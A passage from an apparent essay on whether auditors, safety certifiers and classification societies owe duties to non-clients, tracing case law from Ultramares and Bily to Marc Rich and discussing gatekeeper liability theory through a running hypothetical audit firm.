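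Britain had reached a similar position two years earlier. Caparo, the plaintiff in *Caparo Industries v. Dickman* (1990), had bought shares in Fidelity, an electrical goods company, and then taken it over. It said Fidelity's accounts showed a profit of about £1.3 million when they should have shown a loss of more than £400,000. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty of care, either as an outside investor or as an existing shareholder buying more. The judges reasoned that the law required audits to help shareholders as a body supervise the managers, not to help anyone decide what to buy. An auditor would owe a duty if it knew that its report would go to a particular person or identifiable group for a particular kind of transaction. Schreiber had cited a 1981 English case as an example of the foreseeability test, so the test lost support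 in Britain too.

The bank's case against Lowe & Pike looks different under each rule, depending on what the auditor knew before it signed:

| Rule | Nobody mentions a loan | Tarn Valley says it will use the report to borrow $50 million from some bank | Tarn Valley names the bank, and Lowe & Pike meets it repeatedly to discuss the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ultramares* | Bank loses | Bank probably loses | Bank wins if informing it was a main purpose of the audit |
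| *Credit Alliance* | Bank loses | Bank loses | Bank wins |
| Section 552 | Bank loses | Bank wins | Bank wins |
| *Rosenblum*, before 1995 | Bank wins if Tarn Valley gave it the report | Bank wins | Bank wins |
| *Bily* | Bank loses | Bank wins, for negligent misrepresentation | Bank wins, for negligent misrepresentation |
| *Caparo* | Bank loses | Bank probably wins | Bank wins |

Most annual audits are like the case in which nobody mentions a loan. In 1992 Lucas counted at least nine states with privity or near-privity rules and at least 17 state and federal decisions that endorsed section 552, so the bank would have lost that case in most of the country.

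### Does allegiance to the public let the public sue?

If an auditor owes "ultimate allegiance" to creditors and investors, it seems strange that they can't recover their losses when it is careless. Both sides in *Bily* quoted the Supreme Court's watchdog passage from 1984. Lucas used it to describe what auditors are for, but on liability he borrowed a line from an English judgment of 1896, that an auditor is "a watchdog, not a bloodhound". Because the client writes the accounts, supplies the information and decides who sees the report, Lucas considered the auditor's role secondary and saw that as a reason to limit its liability.

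Kennard used the passage to support the opposite conclusion. California courts weigh several factors when deciding whether a duty exists, including moral blame. She argued that auditors accept a moral responsibility to lenders and investors, so an auditor whose carelessness harms them is as blameworthy as a lawyer who makes a careless mistake in a will. She wrote, "An assurance with no legal recourse is essentially a hoax."

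The Supreme Court's words did not settle the matter for either of them, since the 1984 case was about access to documents. Lucas could consistently accept that the auditor's allegiance runs to the public and still deny the public damages, because that allegiance doesn't determine how much a careless auditor should pay, or to whom. But under his ruling the allegiance has little force in private law, because most investors harmed by a careless audit can't sue, although the client can. A regulator may punish the auditor, but that would not recover the bank's $30 million.

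Lucas rested his decision mainly on policy, starting with the size of the claims. When a company fails, its auditor is often the only party left with money, and faces demands for everything that anyone lent or invested. He also doubted that the audit had mattered much to Osborne's backers, who hoped to get rich quickly from a company that then fell behind on its new model and faced competition from the IBM personal computer. Kennard answered that juries can reject claims from people who did not really rely on an audit. Accounts go out of date within a few years, and only people who relied on them can recover, so the liability is large but limited. If it was still too large, she said, a legislature could cap it at a percentage of the company's reported net worth. If the cap were 10% and the company had reported a net worth of $60 million, Lowe & Pike would owe the bank at most $6 million.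 A cap deals with Cardozo's "indeterminate amount" far more precisely than denying the duty altogether, though courts can't easily create one.

The two also disagreed about whether outsiders can protect themselves. Lucas thought they could check the accounts, pay for their own audit, demand collateral or ask the auditor to report to them directly. That is realistic for a bank lending $50 million but not, as Kennard pointed out, for the retired teacher with a few thousand dollars to invest, and a separate audit for every lender would be wasteful. Lucas replied that anyone who understands an audit report also understands its limits, and anyone who doesn't has no reasonable basis for relying on it. But the teacher can know that a clean opinion is good news without knowing how auditors choose their samples, and companies publish clean opinions partly because people like the teacher find them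 reassuring.

Schreiber had predicted that wider liability would make firms audit more thoroughly, but Lucas found no data to support this. If investors sue whenever a company collapses, however good the audit was, extra care does little to protect the auditor, who may do better to avoid young companies. Kennard thought it was more dangerous to leave enforcement to the client, which often wants a clean opinion more than a careful audit and may not suffer from an error that makes its accounts look better.

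The client's right to sue sometimes matters, because a bankruptcy trustee can take it over. Ostling (1986), in *Under the spreading chestnut tree, accountants' legal liability*, describes the collapse of the drug company McKesson & Robbins in 1938, when investigators found that $10 million of its inventory and $9 million of the debts owed to it were fictitious. Price Waterhouse settled the trustee's claim by returning five years of audit fees, $522,402. The profession then made it standard practice to observe inventory, the step Lowe & Pike skipped. Scandal and the threat of regulation improved audits in this case without a court having to recognize any duty to outsiders.

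The judges also disagreed about insurance. Schreiber noted that accounting firms could apparently insure against claims under the securities laws, and saw no reason they couldn't insure against these. Firms would pass the cost on to clients through higher fees, which would spread it widely. Lucas thought investors could spread their losses just as well by diversifying. Ostling, who worked for Arthur Young and so had an interest in the answer, warned that fear of large judgments might drive insurers away from the profession. Lucas would not consider insurance surveys submitted by the accountants' own society, because nobody had tested them.

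Kennard asked whether audits cost more or were harder to get in New Jersey than in New York, and answered that "we simply do not know." She still inferred that the foreseeability rule could not be causing serious harm, because legislatures would otherwise have abolished it. New Jersey's legislature did abolish it within three years. That weakens her inference but doesn't prove that the rule was causing serious harm, since legislatures also respond to well-organized professions. Some scholars would go further than Kennard and make gatekeepers such as auditors and credit-rating agencies liable without proof of fault. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher 2026) traces this proposal back to the financial markets.

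### What federal securities law adds

Cardozo had said that only a legislature should make so large a change. Two years later, Congress made it for one group of outsiders in section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. Suppose Tarn Valley sells $100 million of new shares to the public and, with Lowe & Pike's consent, includes the audited accounts in its registration statement, the document a company files before such a sale. If the teacher buys some of those shares, the teacher only has to show that the statement contained a material error. Lowe & Pike is then liable for the loss unless it can prove that it investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe the accounts, which would be hard because it skipped the stock count.

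Section 11 reverses the usual burden of proof, but it also limits the auditor's risk. The auditor knows that its audience is the buyers in a particular offering, and damages cannot exceed the amount of the offering. Schreiber and Kennard took this as evidence that auditors can bear liability to people who never hired them. Lucas instead concluded that Congress had been generous to investors only where the auditor could measure its potential liability in advance.

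A careless auditor is much less likely to be liable to investors who buy outside a new offering. If the teacher buys existing shares after reading Tarn Valley's annual report, section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 allows a claim for misstatements in documents filed with the SEC, but the auditor has a defense if it acted in good faith and didn't know that the statement was false. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), customers of a small Chicago brokerage sued its auditors under section 10(b), the Act's broader anti-fraud provision. The head of the brokerage had stolen their money, and the auditors had failed to discover his rule that nobody else could open his mail. The Supreme Court held that negligence was not enough and that investors had to prove an intent to deceive. Lower courts have generally accepted recklessness too, which is still far worse than ordinary carelessness.

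Later rulings also limited whom investors can sue for fraud. In *Central Bank of Denver v. First Interstate Bank of Denver* (1994), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot use section 10(b) against someone who merely helped another person's fraud. Congress responded in 1995 by letting the SEC, but not investors, pursue such helpers. Then *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011) held that the "maker" of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over it. Lowe & Pike is the maker of its own audit opinion, so investors can still sue if it signs one it knows is false. But if one of its partners helps draft a misleading press release about Tarn Valley's profits, Tarn Valley is the maker.

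None of this helps the bank. These laws protect people who buy or sell securities, and an ordinary bank loan generally isn't one.

### Auditors as fiduciaries

US courts have generally refused to treat an independent auditor as a fiduciary for either the client or investors, largely because the auditor has to be independent. An accountant may become a fiduciary by managing a client's money or advising it on investments.

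Cardozo drew a similar line in *Ultramares*. The lender had cited a case in which a trust company was liable to a buyer of bonds that it had falsely certified. Cardozo found that case different because the trust company was a trustee and the buyer was about to become one of the people for whom it held property, whereas Touche, Niven held no property for Ultramares. Even Kennard asked only for ordinary liability in negligence. If auditors had been fiduciaries of the investing public, investors might have been able to recover audit fees earned under a conflict of interest without showing any loss, but no opinion in these cases suggests that they could.

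### Why purely financial loss is different

The plaintiffs in all these cases had lost money but had not been physically hurt, a distinction Cardozo emphasized. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), he had held a careless carmaker liable to a driver who had bought the car from a dealer. In *Ultramares*, he contrasted the "physical force" that a manufacturer releases with "the circulation of a thought". A defective balance sheet can mislead many more people than a defective car can injure, because anyone who gets a copy may rely on it, and there is no limit to how much each of them can lose.

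Lucas gave a standard example in a footnote. A driver who causes a crash on a bridge has to pay for the injuries and the damaged cars. But if the crash closes the bridge for a day, hardly any court would make the driver compensate the thousands of people who lost business because they couldn't cross.

Schreiber was more critical of the distinction. He compared Cardozo's two opinions and noted that in *MacPherson* it had made no difference whether the maker knew who would use the product. The contrast explains why a court might want to limit financial claims, but it doesn't show where the limit should be. It also makes these rulings poor guides to cases in which a careless approval leads to physical injury, where courts have been more willing to find a duty to strangers.

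## Why should a paid professional answer to strangers?

The judges in these cases argued mainly about who should bear the loss after a bad audit, and said less about why an auditor would protect outsiders when the company pays the fee and wants a clean opinion. Since the 1980s, legal scholars have offered an economic answer: a good auditor's reputation is worth more than any one client's fees, and the threat of damages can keep auditors honest when it isn't. There is also a moral answer, which would hold even if honesty were unprofitable.

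### Renting a reputation

A share price can reflect only what traders know. Gilson and Kraakman (1984), in *The Mechanisms of Market Efficiency*, argued that a fact affects the price faster when more traders know it, and that more traders know it when it costs less to acquire, process and verify. If Tarn Valley Pumps announces that it has lost its biggest dealer, professional traders will move the price almost at once, even if the retired teacher never hears the news. If only a few insiders know that $9 million of pumps do not exist, the price will adjust slowly, as other traders notice unusual selling. An auditor makes verification cheaper because one firm can count the pumps for everyone.

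A company could instead vouch for itself. Gilson and Kraakman noted that sellers often invest in a reputation that would lose value if their goods turned out worse than promised, which gives buyers some reason to believe them. But Tarn Valley may sell new shares only once in ten years, and its managers might decide that the gain from one successful lie outweighs the damage to its reputation. It can reassure investors by hiring an auditor they already trust. *The New, Post-Reputation Wall Street*, a chapter of the book *The Death of Corporate Reputation*, describes this as renting the auditor's reputation. If hiring the auditor cuts Tarn Valley's cost of raising money by $1.5 million a year, the company gains as long as the annual fee is lower than that. The auditor's future business is its reputational capital, and the auditor stands to lose much of that business if investors learn that it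 approved false accounts.

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, defines a gatekeeper as "a reputational intermediary who provides verification or certification services to investors", and *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers* (Partnoy, 2004) adopts his definition. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) had used the word more broadly, for any private party who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. *Reluctant Guardians* (Boatright, 2007) includes bartenders and gun dealers, who can turn a customer away but don't certify anything. Auditors are gatekeepers in both senses, since investors trust their reputation and a listed company needs their opinion. An AI evaluator whose approval no developer needs may fit only Coffee's definition, because it may have a reputation to protect but can't disrupt misconduct by withholding approval.

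### When a gatekeeper is worth enlisting

Kraakman asked when the law should penalize gatekeepers, people who could have prevented misconduct but neither committed it nor were its main beneficiaries. In Boatright's summary, Kraakman thought this made sense if penalties on the wrongdoer don't deter well enough, the market gives gatekeepers too little reason to act, and legal rules can get gatekeepers to deter misconduct reliably and at low cost.

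Penalties on the wrongdoer fail most obviously when the wrongdoer has no money left, as when the bank came to collect from Tarn Valley. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) finds the same thing in an economic model of platforms that connect firms with users. If harmful firms can and must pay for all the harm they do, the platform doesn't need to be liable too. If they can't, making the platform pay the remainder gives it a reason to keep harmful firms out by charging more and investing in auditing. According to the 2025 version, how much the platform should pay depends on factors such as whether users have to consent to the interaction and whether anyone can observe the platform's effort.

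Auditors struggle to block false accounts reliably because a client rejected by one firm can go to another. Suppose Tarn Valley can approach ten audit firms, and each has an independent 90% chance of refusing to sign false accounts. The chance that at least one signs is still about 65%. Auditors are a better safeguard when the client has fewer firms to choose from, or when the next auditor finds out why the last one left.

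A gatekeeper only has to refuse. Kraakman contrasted this with mandatory whistleblowing, which requires the professional to report suspicions to someone else and can do far more harm to a suspected company. Tarn Valley would have to find another auditor if Lowe & Pike wrongly refused to sign, but news that Lowe & Pike had wrongly reported it to the authorities for fraud could put it out of business.

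### Would an auditor risk its name for one client?

Most of the argument since then has been about market incentives. If auditors protect their reputations well enough without the threat of lawsuits, there is little need to make them liable to outsiders. Easterbrook (1990) came close to saying they do in *DiLeo v. Ernst & Young*. Rocco and Louise DiLeo had bought securities in Continental Illinois, a bank that needed about $2 billion of public money after its risky loans went bad. They accused its auditor of fraud for approving accounts that set aside too little for those loans. In their complaint, they did not identify a single loan that the auditor should have caught or explain what anyone at the firm had to gain.

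Easterbrook's appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case. He wrote that "an accountant's greatest asset is its reputation for honesty", and that two years of audit fees were far less than the firm would lose if people thought it would hide a client's fraud. He accepted that the partners on the audit might have different interests from the firm's, but thought it would have been irrational for any of them to join in, because covering up a fraud would end even a very promising career. The Journal of Accountancy (1998) reported a later case in which the judge also saw no sign of a motive, because nothing suggested that the auditor had received more than its usual fees.

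The ruling concerned what a plaintiff has to allege. Easterbrook allowed that people sometimes act irrationally, and the DiLeos might have avoided dismissal by showing that the auditor knew particular loans had gone bad. But his argument is also a claim about incentives, which is easy to test with invented numbers.

Suppose an audit firm, Lowe & Pike, earns $1 million a year from each of 200 clients. Tarn Valley offers it an extra $5 million for a clean opinion on false accounts. There is a 10% chance that someone exposes the deal, in which case 60 clients would leave for ten years and the firm would lose $600 million in fees. The expected loss is $60 million, so the firm should refuse on financial grounds alone.

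The partner in charge of the audit faces a different choice. Suppose the partner would earn a $500,000 bonus for bringing in the extra money and bear 1/500 of any loss to the firm. The choice is different again for a new audit firm with only three clients, all of which would leave after a scandal.

| Who decides | Gain from signing | Expected loss | Better off signing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowe & Pike | $5 million | 10% of $600 million = $60 million | No |
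| The partner | $500,000 | 1/500 of $60 million = $120,000 | Yes |
| New firm with three clients | $5 million | 10% of $30 million = $3 million | Yes |

These sums assume that everyone cares only about money and is indifferent to risk, that a dollar in ten years is worth a dollar today, that firms save nothing when they have fewer clients, and that nobody sues or goes to prison. They also assume that Tarn Valley stays on as an ordinary client if the auditor refuses. None of this matters much for Lowe & Pike. Discounting future fees at 10% a year cuts its expected loss to about $37 million. If only a fifth of those fees is profit, the loss falls to about $7 million, which is still more than the bribe. But honesty may be more expensive for the new firm than these sums show. If Tarn Valley would leave after a refusal, the firm loses another $10 million over ten years by being honest.

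The chance of exposure matters most. On the original figures, Lowe & Pike should refuse unless that chance is below about 1 in 120. Partnoy pointed out in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (2001) that investors often can't tell, even afterwards, whether a gatekeeper did its job, because share prices fall for many reasons. Easterbrook himself warned in his opinion against inferring fraud from a company's decline, since only a fraction of declines reflect fraud. That is sensible law, but if outsiders can't easily tell whether a bank's failure reflects a crooked audit or bad luck, the auditor's reputation is at less risk than he supposed.

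His point about careers changes the partner's calculation. If the partner earns $1 million a year and has 15 years left to work, exposure would cost $15 million in pay. With a 10% chance of exposure, the expected loss is $1.5 million, and the bonus is no longer worth the risk. But a partner who retires next year has an expected loss in pay of only $100,000. And a partner whose job depends on keeping Tarn Valley may be certain to lose that job by refusing to sign, but has only a 10% chance of losing it by signing.

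Gilson and Kraakman noted the retirement problem in 1984, writing that the gains from opportunism "may well exceed the costs of lost reputation" for someone near the end of a business. Partnoy asked why scholars who doubted that reputation kept companies honest were so ready to believe that it kept auditors honest. Part of the answer, as the table shows, is that Lowe & Pike has 200 relationships at stake, while Tarn Valley may not face investors again for years. Partnoy accepted that gatekeepers probably deal with the markets more often than their clients do, but he doubted that the difference was always large enough to matter. He also thought that annual bonuses encourage staff to use up a reputation that belongs to the whole firm. Two decades after their paper, Gilson and Kraakman said they had become "appropriately more skeptical" of the institutions that supply markets with information.

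### Making gatekeepers pay without proof of fault

Damages could make up for what reputation lacks. After Enron, several scholars wanted strict liability, under which an auditor pays when the accounts prove fraudulent, even if it was careful. One advantage is that this avoids an expensive trial over whether the auditor was careful enough.

Partnoy's 2001 version would make each gatekeeper pay a share of whatever the company pays investors for securities fraud. The gatekeeper would announce its share in advance, subject to a legal minimum of perhaps 1% to 5%. If Lowe & Pike accepted 10% and Tarn Valley settled with its investors for $100 million, Lowe & Pike would owe $10 million. Investors could also treat the percentage as a rough measure of how much the auditor trusted the accounts.

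Coffee agreed about strict liability but thought that setting it as a percentage of losses could bankrupt an audit firm. He gave the example of a very large company that loses $50 billion in market value, 10% of which is $5 billion. He proposed capping the auditor's liability at a multiple, such as ten times, of the highest annual revenue it had recently received from the client. He also doubted that the four remaining giant audit firms would compete to accept more liability than the legal minimum, or that investors would pay attention to the percentage during a stock market bubble.

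Partnoy replied in 2004 that companies pay far less in damages than they lose in market value. In each year from 2000 to 2002, the average settlement in a securities class action was between about $15 million and $24 million, leaving out one of $3.5 billion. The average audit fee among 1,240 US companies was $1.3 million, so a cap of ten times the fee would be $13 million, not very different from the average settlement. But under a revenue cap, Lowe & Pike would owe no more for a $2 billion fraud than for a $20 million one, and would have little reason to worry more about the larger. Partnoy also objected that Coffee's rule would make an auditor pay the full multiple for a trivial fraud. The objection fails if the multiple is a cap on an insurance policy, as Partnoy describes it, because an insurer with a $10 million cap pays only $100 on a $100 loss.

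Whether liability would deter the new firm in the table depends on the details. The firm would turn down Tarn Valley's $5 million if liability added more than $2 million to its expected loss. If Tarn Valley pays the bribe as an audit fee, its payments for the year total $6 million, Coffee's cap is $60 million, and a 10% chance of paying that is enough to deter the firm. If Tarn Valley calls the bribe a consulting fee and the rule counts only audit fees, the cap is $10 million, the expected loss rises by at most $1 million, and the firm signs. Partnoy raised the question of what counts as revenue. His own rule would not stop the firm either if its share were 5% and the settlement $100 million, since a 10% chance of paying $5 million adds only $500,000 to its expected loss. A firm that earns $3 million a year also can't pay $60 million without insurance, which would shift much of the loss to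 someone else.

Neither rule does much to deter the partner. Another $60 million in damages would add only $12,000 to the partner's expected loss, so the firm would still have to police its own people.

Liability also costs honest companies money. Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, argues that gatekeepers who face more liability will charge more, and that the higher price may drive away only law-abiding clients. Suppose 100 companies each pay $1 million for an audit. Two are frauds, and each of those exposes the auditor to an expected $20 million in damages. If the auditor can't tell which two, it has to add $400,000 to every bill to cover the $40 million total. The frauds will pay, because a clean opinion is worth far more than that to them. If 40 honest companies leave the stock market instead, the $40 million is split among 60 clients, and the surcharge rises to about $670,000.

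Easterbrook had made a similar objection in *DiLeo*, predicting that companies would buy less auditing at a higher price. Hamdani adds that liability gives auditors a reason to monitor their clients. If spending an extra $50,000 on each of the original 100 companies lets the auditor find and drop one of the frauds, the surcharge falls to about $250,000, including the cost of the checks. So the case for strict liability is strongest where auditors can find fraud cheaply and have been choosing not to look.

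Eckstein and Shapira's recent paper *Compliance Gatekeepers* criticizes *in pari delicto*, a doctrine that stops a party who shared in wrongdoing from suing over it. The doctrine blocks many claims against careless gatekeepers. If Tarn Valley's own managers invented the missing pumps, it may block even a suit by the company's bankruptcy trustee. Eckstein and Shapira also think regulators should not treat companies more leniently for relying on outside experts unless those experts face a real threat of liability or are at least subject to some transparency.

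Requiring auditors to report early warnings to a regulator would be another way to deal with those who prefer not to know. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) calls one such proposal promising, partly because gatekeepers would have to act before close ties to the client weakened their judgment. But Easterbrook thought accountants had no duty to "search and sing", because clients who feared it would withhold documents. The Supreme Court had been much less worried about clients withholding information when it let the IRS read Arthur Young's papers, but a company has more to fear from an auditor who must volunteer suspicions than from one who must hand over files on request.

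### The moral argument

The arguments so far treat the auditor's honesty as something to buy at the right price, and Boatright thinks morality requires little more. He considers whether gatekeepers such as auditors have duties because they would otherwise be complicit in wrongdoing, because they agreed to the role, or because they should protect people from harm. He concludes that their responsibilities should be whatever investors would choose and pay for, since investors bear the costs and receive the benefits. Investors would want the most cost-effective way to deter fraud, and would even give up compensation if that made deterrence cheaper.

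This explains well why an auditor needn't look for every fraud regardless of cost. It works less well when the people at risk have no say in how much protection to buy. If a criminal uses an AI model to steal a hospital patient's records, the patient had no part in any bargain among the developer's investors, who would probably buy too little protection for the patient. Even in accounting, a supplier who gives Tarn Valley credit could lose money without owning a share.

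A more direct argument starts from the professional's position:

1. The professional invites strangers to rely on a statement.
2. The professional can see evidence that those strangers can't.
3. The law often reserves the work for licensed members of the profession.
4. The professional can prevent serious harm to the strangers at little cost.
5. Anyone in that position ought to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm, even if the client objects.
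6. So the professional owes the strangers those steps.

Someone might reject premise 5 by arguing that we owe strangers nothing except to leave them alone. That view would excuse an auditor who stayed silent, but not one who signed false accounts, because deceiving people is a way of interfering with them. The other premises are factual, and dropping them one at a time shows which duties depend on each.

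A professional's duty to make a statement careful enough for strangers depends on having invited them to rely on it, but the duty to act on a known and serious danger does not. Suppose Lowe & Pike writes a confidential memo for Tarn Valley's managers, and the bank gets a copy and relies on it to make a loan. An extra day's work might have prevented the bank's loss, but it seems unfair to blame the firm, because it never offered the memo for that purpose. Now suppose that while working on the memo, the firm's staff learn that the pumps are electrocuting farmers. It would be wrong for them to do nothing, even though the firm still hasn't invited any strangers to rely on its work.

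A professional without special access still has a duty to be honest, but we can demand less checking from them. A television pundit who has read only the published accounts should not tell viewers that the pumps are all in the warehouse, but nobody could blame the pundit for failing to discover that the warehouse is empty.

The monopoly is the easiest premise to give up. Federal securities law did not yet require audits when Touche, Niven certified Fred Stern's balance sheet in 1924, but that did not excuse the firm's carelessness. So the argument can also apply to someone without a license or a captive market, such as an AI evaluator that a developer hires by choice. A monopoly does justify asking more of auditors. Congress guarantees them customers, so it is fair to expect them to accept inspections and unwelcome rules in return. That guarantee also weakens the reputational argument because,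 as Partnoy argued, it gives gatekeepers something valuable that does not depend on their reputation. Sixty clients that leave Lowe & Pike must still hire an auditor, and the other firms may have had scandals too.

An auditor has to look only for fraud it can prevent without great expense. Partnoy gives the example of Aurora Foods, whose managers allegedly disabled their accounting software and created a second set of books. He thought any gatekeeper would have found that fraud very expensive to uncover, and it would be unreasonable to demand that auditors catch every scheme like it. But an auditor who came across the second set of books would still have to refuse to sign. Refusing takes no effort, though the auditor may lose a $1 million client. That loss doesn't excuse signing, because the auditor was only entitled to the fee for an honest opinion.

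### Blocking wrongdoing without taking sides

None of these premises makes the professional loyal to the strangers. A bartender who refuses another drink to a customer with car keys protects cyclists on the road without working for them. Suppose Lowe & Pike finds that Tarn Valley's accounts are accurate but privately thinks the shares cost twice what they are worth, and the teacher is about to buy some. A financial adviser with a fiduciary duty to the teacher would have to speak up. Lowe & Pike has no such duty, and it signs because the accounts are accurate.

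A professional can even owe loyalty to one person and still have to block wrongdoing for the sake of another, as when a lawyer must refuse to help a client commit fraud. Laby (2006), in *Differentiating Gatekeepers*, calls auditors "independent" gatekeepers because they should act as neutral umpires, and lawyers "dependent" ones because they promote the client's ends. Laby argues that independent gatekeepers do the job better, because unconscious bias makes people who serve a client less rigorous when they judge it. A partner who has come to see everything from Tarn Valley's side doesn't need a bribe to go easy on the company, and won't stop to calculate the expected losses.

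Laby's argument is a good reason to free auditors from loyalty to the client, but not to make them loyal to investors instead, since that could bias them too. An auditor devoted to people who had bet on a fall in Tarn Valley's share price might mistake an honest error for fraud. So these theories support the independence that the Supreme Court demanded in *Arthur Young*, and the willingness to refuse, better than they support "ultimate allegiance".

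## What do certifiers, engineers, lawyers and therapists owe to non-clients?

A careless safety check can kill people, whereas a careless audit costs them money. Courts are more willing to let non-clients sue over the safety check, though judges have disagreed in cases about ships and breast implants. Engineers, lawyers and therapists also have duties to non-clients, but these cover narrower dangers and differ in how far they override client confidentiality.

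### Section 324A

The main US rule is section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which also contains the section 552 test for auditors. Section 324A applies when a service provided to one party protects another. The Kansas Court of Appeals quotes the text in *Roe v Kansas Dept Of SRS*, and *Absent a special relationship between plaintiff and defendant*, an Advocate Magazine article on California law, breaks it into five elements.

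Suppose Tarn Valley Pumps hires Harrow Labs to check whether its electric pumps can shock the farmers who use them. Harrow skips a test but passes the pumps, and one of them electrocutes a farmer.

The farmer's family must first show that Harrow undertook to provide a service to someone, whether or not for pay. Kansas courts want evidence that the defendant took on an obligation or meant to help another party, since merely acting is not enough. The family can easily show this because Harrow signed a contract to test the pumps.

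Next, Harrow should have recognized that its service was necessary to protect other people. That is obvious for a shock test, but not for a test of how many liters a pump moves per hour. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), women with silicone breast implants sued Dow Chemical, which had done research on silicones for the implants' manufacturer. The California Supreme Court found no duty, largely because the research was too far removed from the implants for Dow Chemical to have seen it as protecting the women.

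The family must also prove that Harrow was careless and that its carelessness led to physical harm. A bank that lost money on a loan to Tarn Valley could not use this section.

Finally, the family needs one of three further facts:

- **Harrow increased the risk.** It would have done so by advising Tarn Valley to remove a grounding wire. If it only missed an existing fault, the pumps were arguably no more dangerous than before.
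- **Harrow took over a duty that Tarn Valley owed the farmers.** This would be true if Tarn Valley had handed it all the safety testing.
- **Someone relied on Harrow.** Tarn Valley might have canceled its own shock test because Harrow was doing one.

The farmer could have a claim against Harrow without ever having heard of it. Georgia's courts had disagreed about whether an employer's reliance on its insurer was enough. In *Huggins v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Company* (1980), the Georgia Supreme Court adopted section 324A, under which the client's reliance counts as well as the victim's. The section that replaced it in the newer *Restatement (Third)*, as quoted in *torts inspection by liability insurer* (2014), a legal blog post, also counts reliance by "another", which might include a shop that stocked the pumps because they had passed.

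Unlike a lender suing an auditor in most states, the family doesn't have to prove that Harrow knew who would rely on its work.

### Seals of approval

A second basis for claiming damages is what the checker told people. On March 30, 1966, a Californian named Hanberry bought a pair of shoes, wore them the same day, slipped on her vinyl kitchen floor and was severely injured. The shoes carried the seal of *Good Housekeeping*. The magazine charged advertisers to use the seal and told readers it had satisfied itself that the products were "good ones". Hanberry alleged that the magazine had tested the shoes carelessly or not at all.

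In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp* (1969), the California Court of Appeal allowed an injured shoe buyer to sue the publisher whose seal endorsed the shoes for negligent misrepresentation. The court reasoned that the publisher had "loaned its reputation" to sell the shoes and so had to take ordinary care in awarding the seal. Economists later described the same trade as renting an auditor's reputation, but here it led to a duty to strangers. The publisher argued that calling the products "good ones" was just an opinion. The court answered that the publisher had presented itself as a disinterested party with special knowledge, and could be liable for careless opinions as well as careless facts. The publisher also could not limit its liability for an injury by promising a replacement or refund on the seal.

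Hanberry also wanted the publisher held liable without proof of carelessness, as a manufacturer might be, but the court refused. The seal implied only that someone had examined samples and approved the general design, so the court thought it unfair to hold the publisher liable for a manufacturing defect in a single pair. The court ruled before any trial, so nobody had yet decided whether the shoes were unusually slippery.

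*Hanberry* relied on section 311 of the *Restatement*, which covers physical harm from careless false information. The victim can be the person who relied on the information or a third person whom the speaker should have expected to be in danger as a result. If a farm manager buys pumps because of Harrow's certificate, a farmhand injured by one of them may have a claim without ever having seen the certificate.

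Later courts have kept the rule narrow. In *Walters v. Seventeen Magazine* (1987), the California Court of Appeal distinguished *Hanberry* and dismissed a claim against a magazine over a product it had advertised. The law firm Severson & Werson describes a buyer who complained that a certifier had falsely vouched for the humane treatment of chickens. The buyer couldn't use section 311 because nobody had been physically hurt.

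A report can also be too limited to support a legal claim. InforMEA, a database of environmental law, summarizes *Sutradhar v Natural Environment Research Council* (2006). A man in Bangladesh who said he had drunk water containing arsenic sued a British research body over its geological report on the water, arguing that the report had led health authorities not to protect him. The House of Lords rejected his claim. One difficulty was that the report did not purport to certify the water as fit to drink, so it was hard to call the scientists negligent for not testing for arsenic.

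### Ships that should not have sailed

Ship classification societies have been in a similar position to auditors for more than 150 years. They inspect ships, decide whether each one meets their standards and publish the results. The shipowner pays, while insurers, charterers and cargo owners rely on the results. An owner whose ship loses its classification can't insure it at a reasonable price.

In February 1986 the *Nicholas H*, carrying lead and zinc from South America, developed cracks in its hull and anchored off Puerto Rico. A surveyor from the Japanese society Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (NKK) recommended permanent repairs, which would have meant unloading the cargo and putting the ship in dry dock. The owners objected, and the surveyor accepted temporary repairs. The ship sailed on March 2, the new welds cracked the next day, and it sank on March 9 with its cargo, worth more than $6 million.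 Nobody died. The law capped the shipowners' liability based on the ship's tonnage, so they settled for about $500,000, and the cargo owners sued NKK for the remaining $5.7 million.

In *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* (1995), the House of Lords assumed that a surveyor's carelessness had sunk a ship, but still ruled, four to one, for NKK, the surveyor's classification society. Lord Steyn was willing to assume that the surveyor's relationship with the cargo owners was close enough for a duty of care. But he thought a duty would be unfair, mainly because international rules already divided the risk between shipowners and cargo owners, and both sides had bought insurance on that basis. If NKK had to pay, it would pass the cost on to shipowners, who would lose the benefit of their liability cap.

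NKK's public role also counted in its favor. Steyn noted that it was a non-profit that existed to protect lives and ships, and he worried that fear of lawsuits would make it defensive or unwilling to survey the ships that most needed it. He therefore treated a public role as a reason to protect the surveyor from claims, whereas the US Supreme Court in *Arthur Young* had treated it as a reason to demand more of auditors.

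Lord Lloyd dissented. He said that hospitals are often charities too and still have to take care, and that nobody had produced evidence about what insurance would cost NKK. A ship repairer who carelessly left a hatch unsecured would have to pay for the ruined cargo, and Lloyd saw no reason to treat differently the surveyor who told the repairer what to do. He also thought a court could limit the duty to surveys of a damaged ship with its cargo aboard, which would answer Steyn's worry about the 14,500 surveys that NKK carried out each year.

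Lloyd made the stronger argument about insurance costs, since the majority was guessing. But Steyn's point about the existing bargain is strong, because cargo owners can insure their goods and most do.

A sailor has made no such bargain. Lloyd considered it "almost self-evident" that the surveyor owed the crew a duty of care, since he knew they might die if he let an unsafe ship sail. The surveyor had no legal power to stop the ship, but in practice the owners would not have sailed without his approval. The majority didn't rule on whether he owed the crew a duty. In 1998 the English Court of Appeal took a view like Lloyd's after a light aircraft crashed because its propeller did not match its gearbox. It held that the inspector and the association that had certified the aircraft owed a duty of care to an injured passenger, and that *Marc Rich* should not bar ordinary injury claims.

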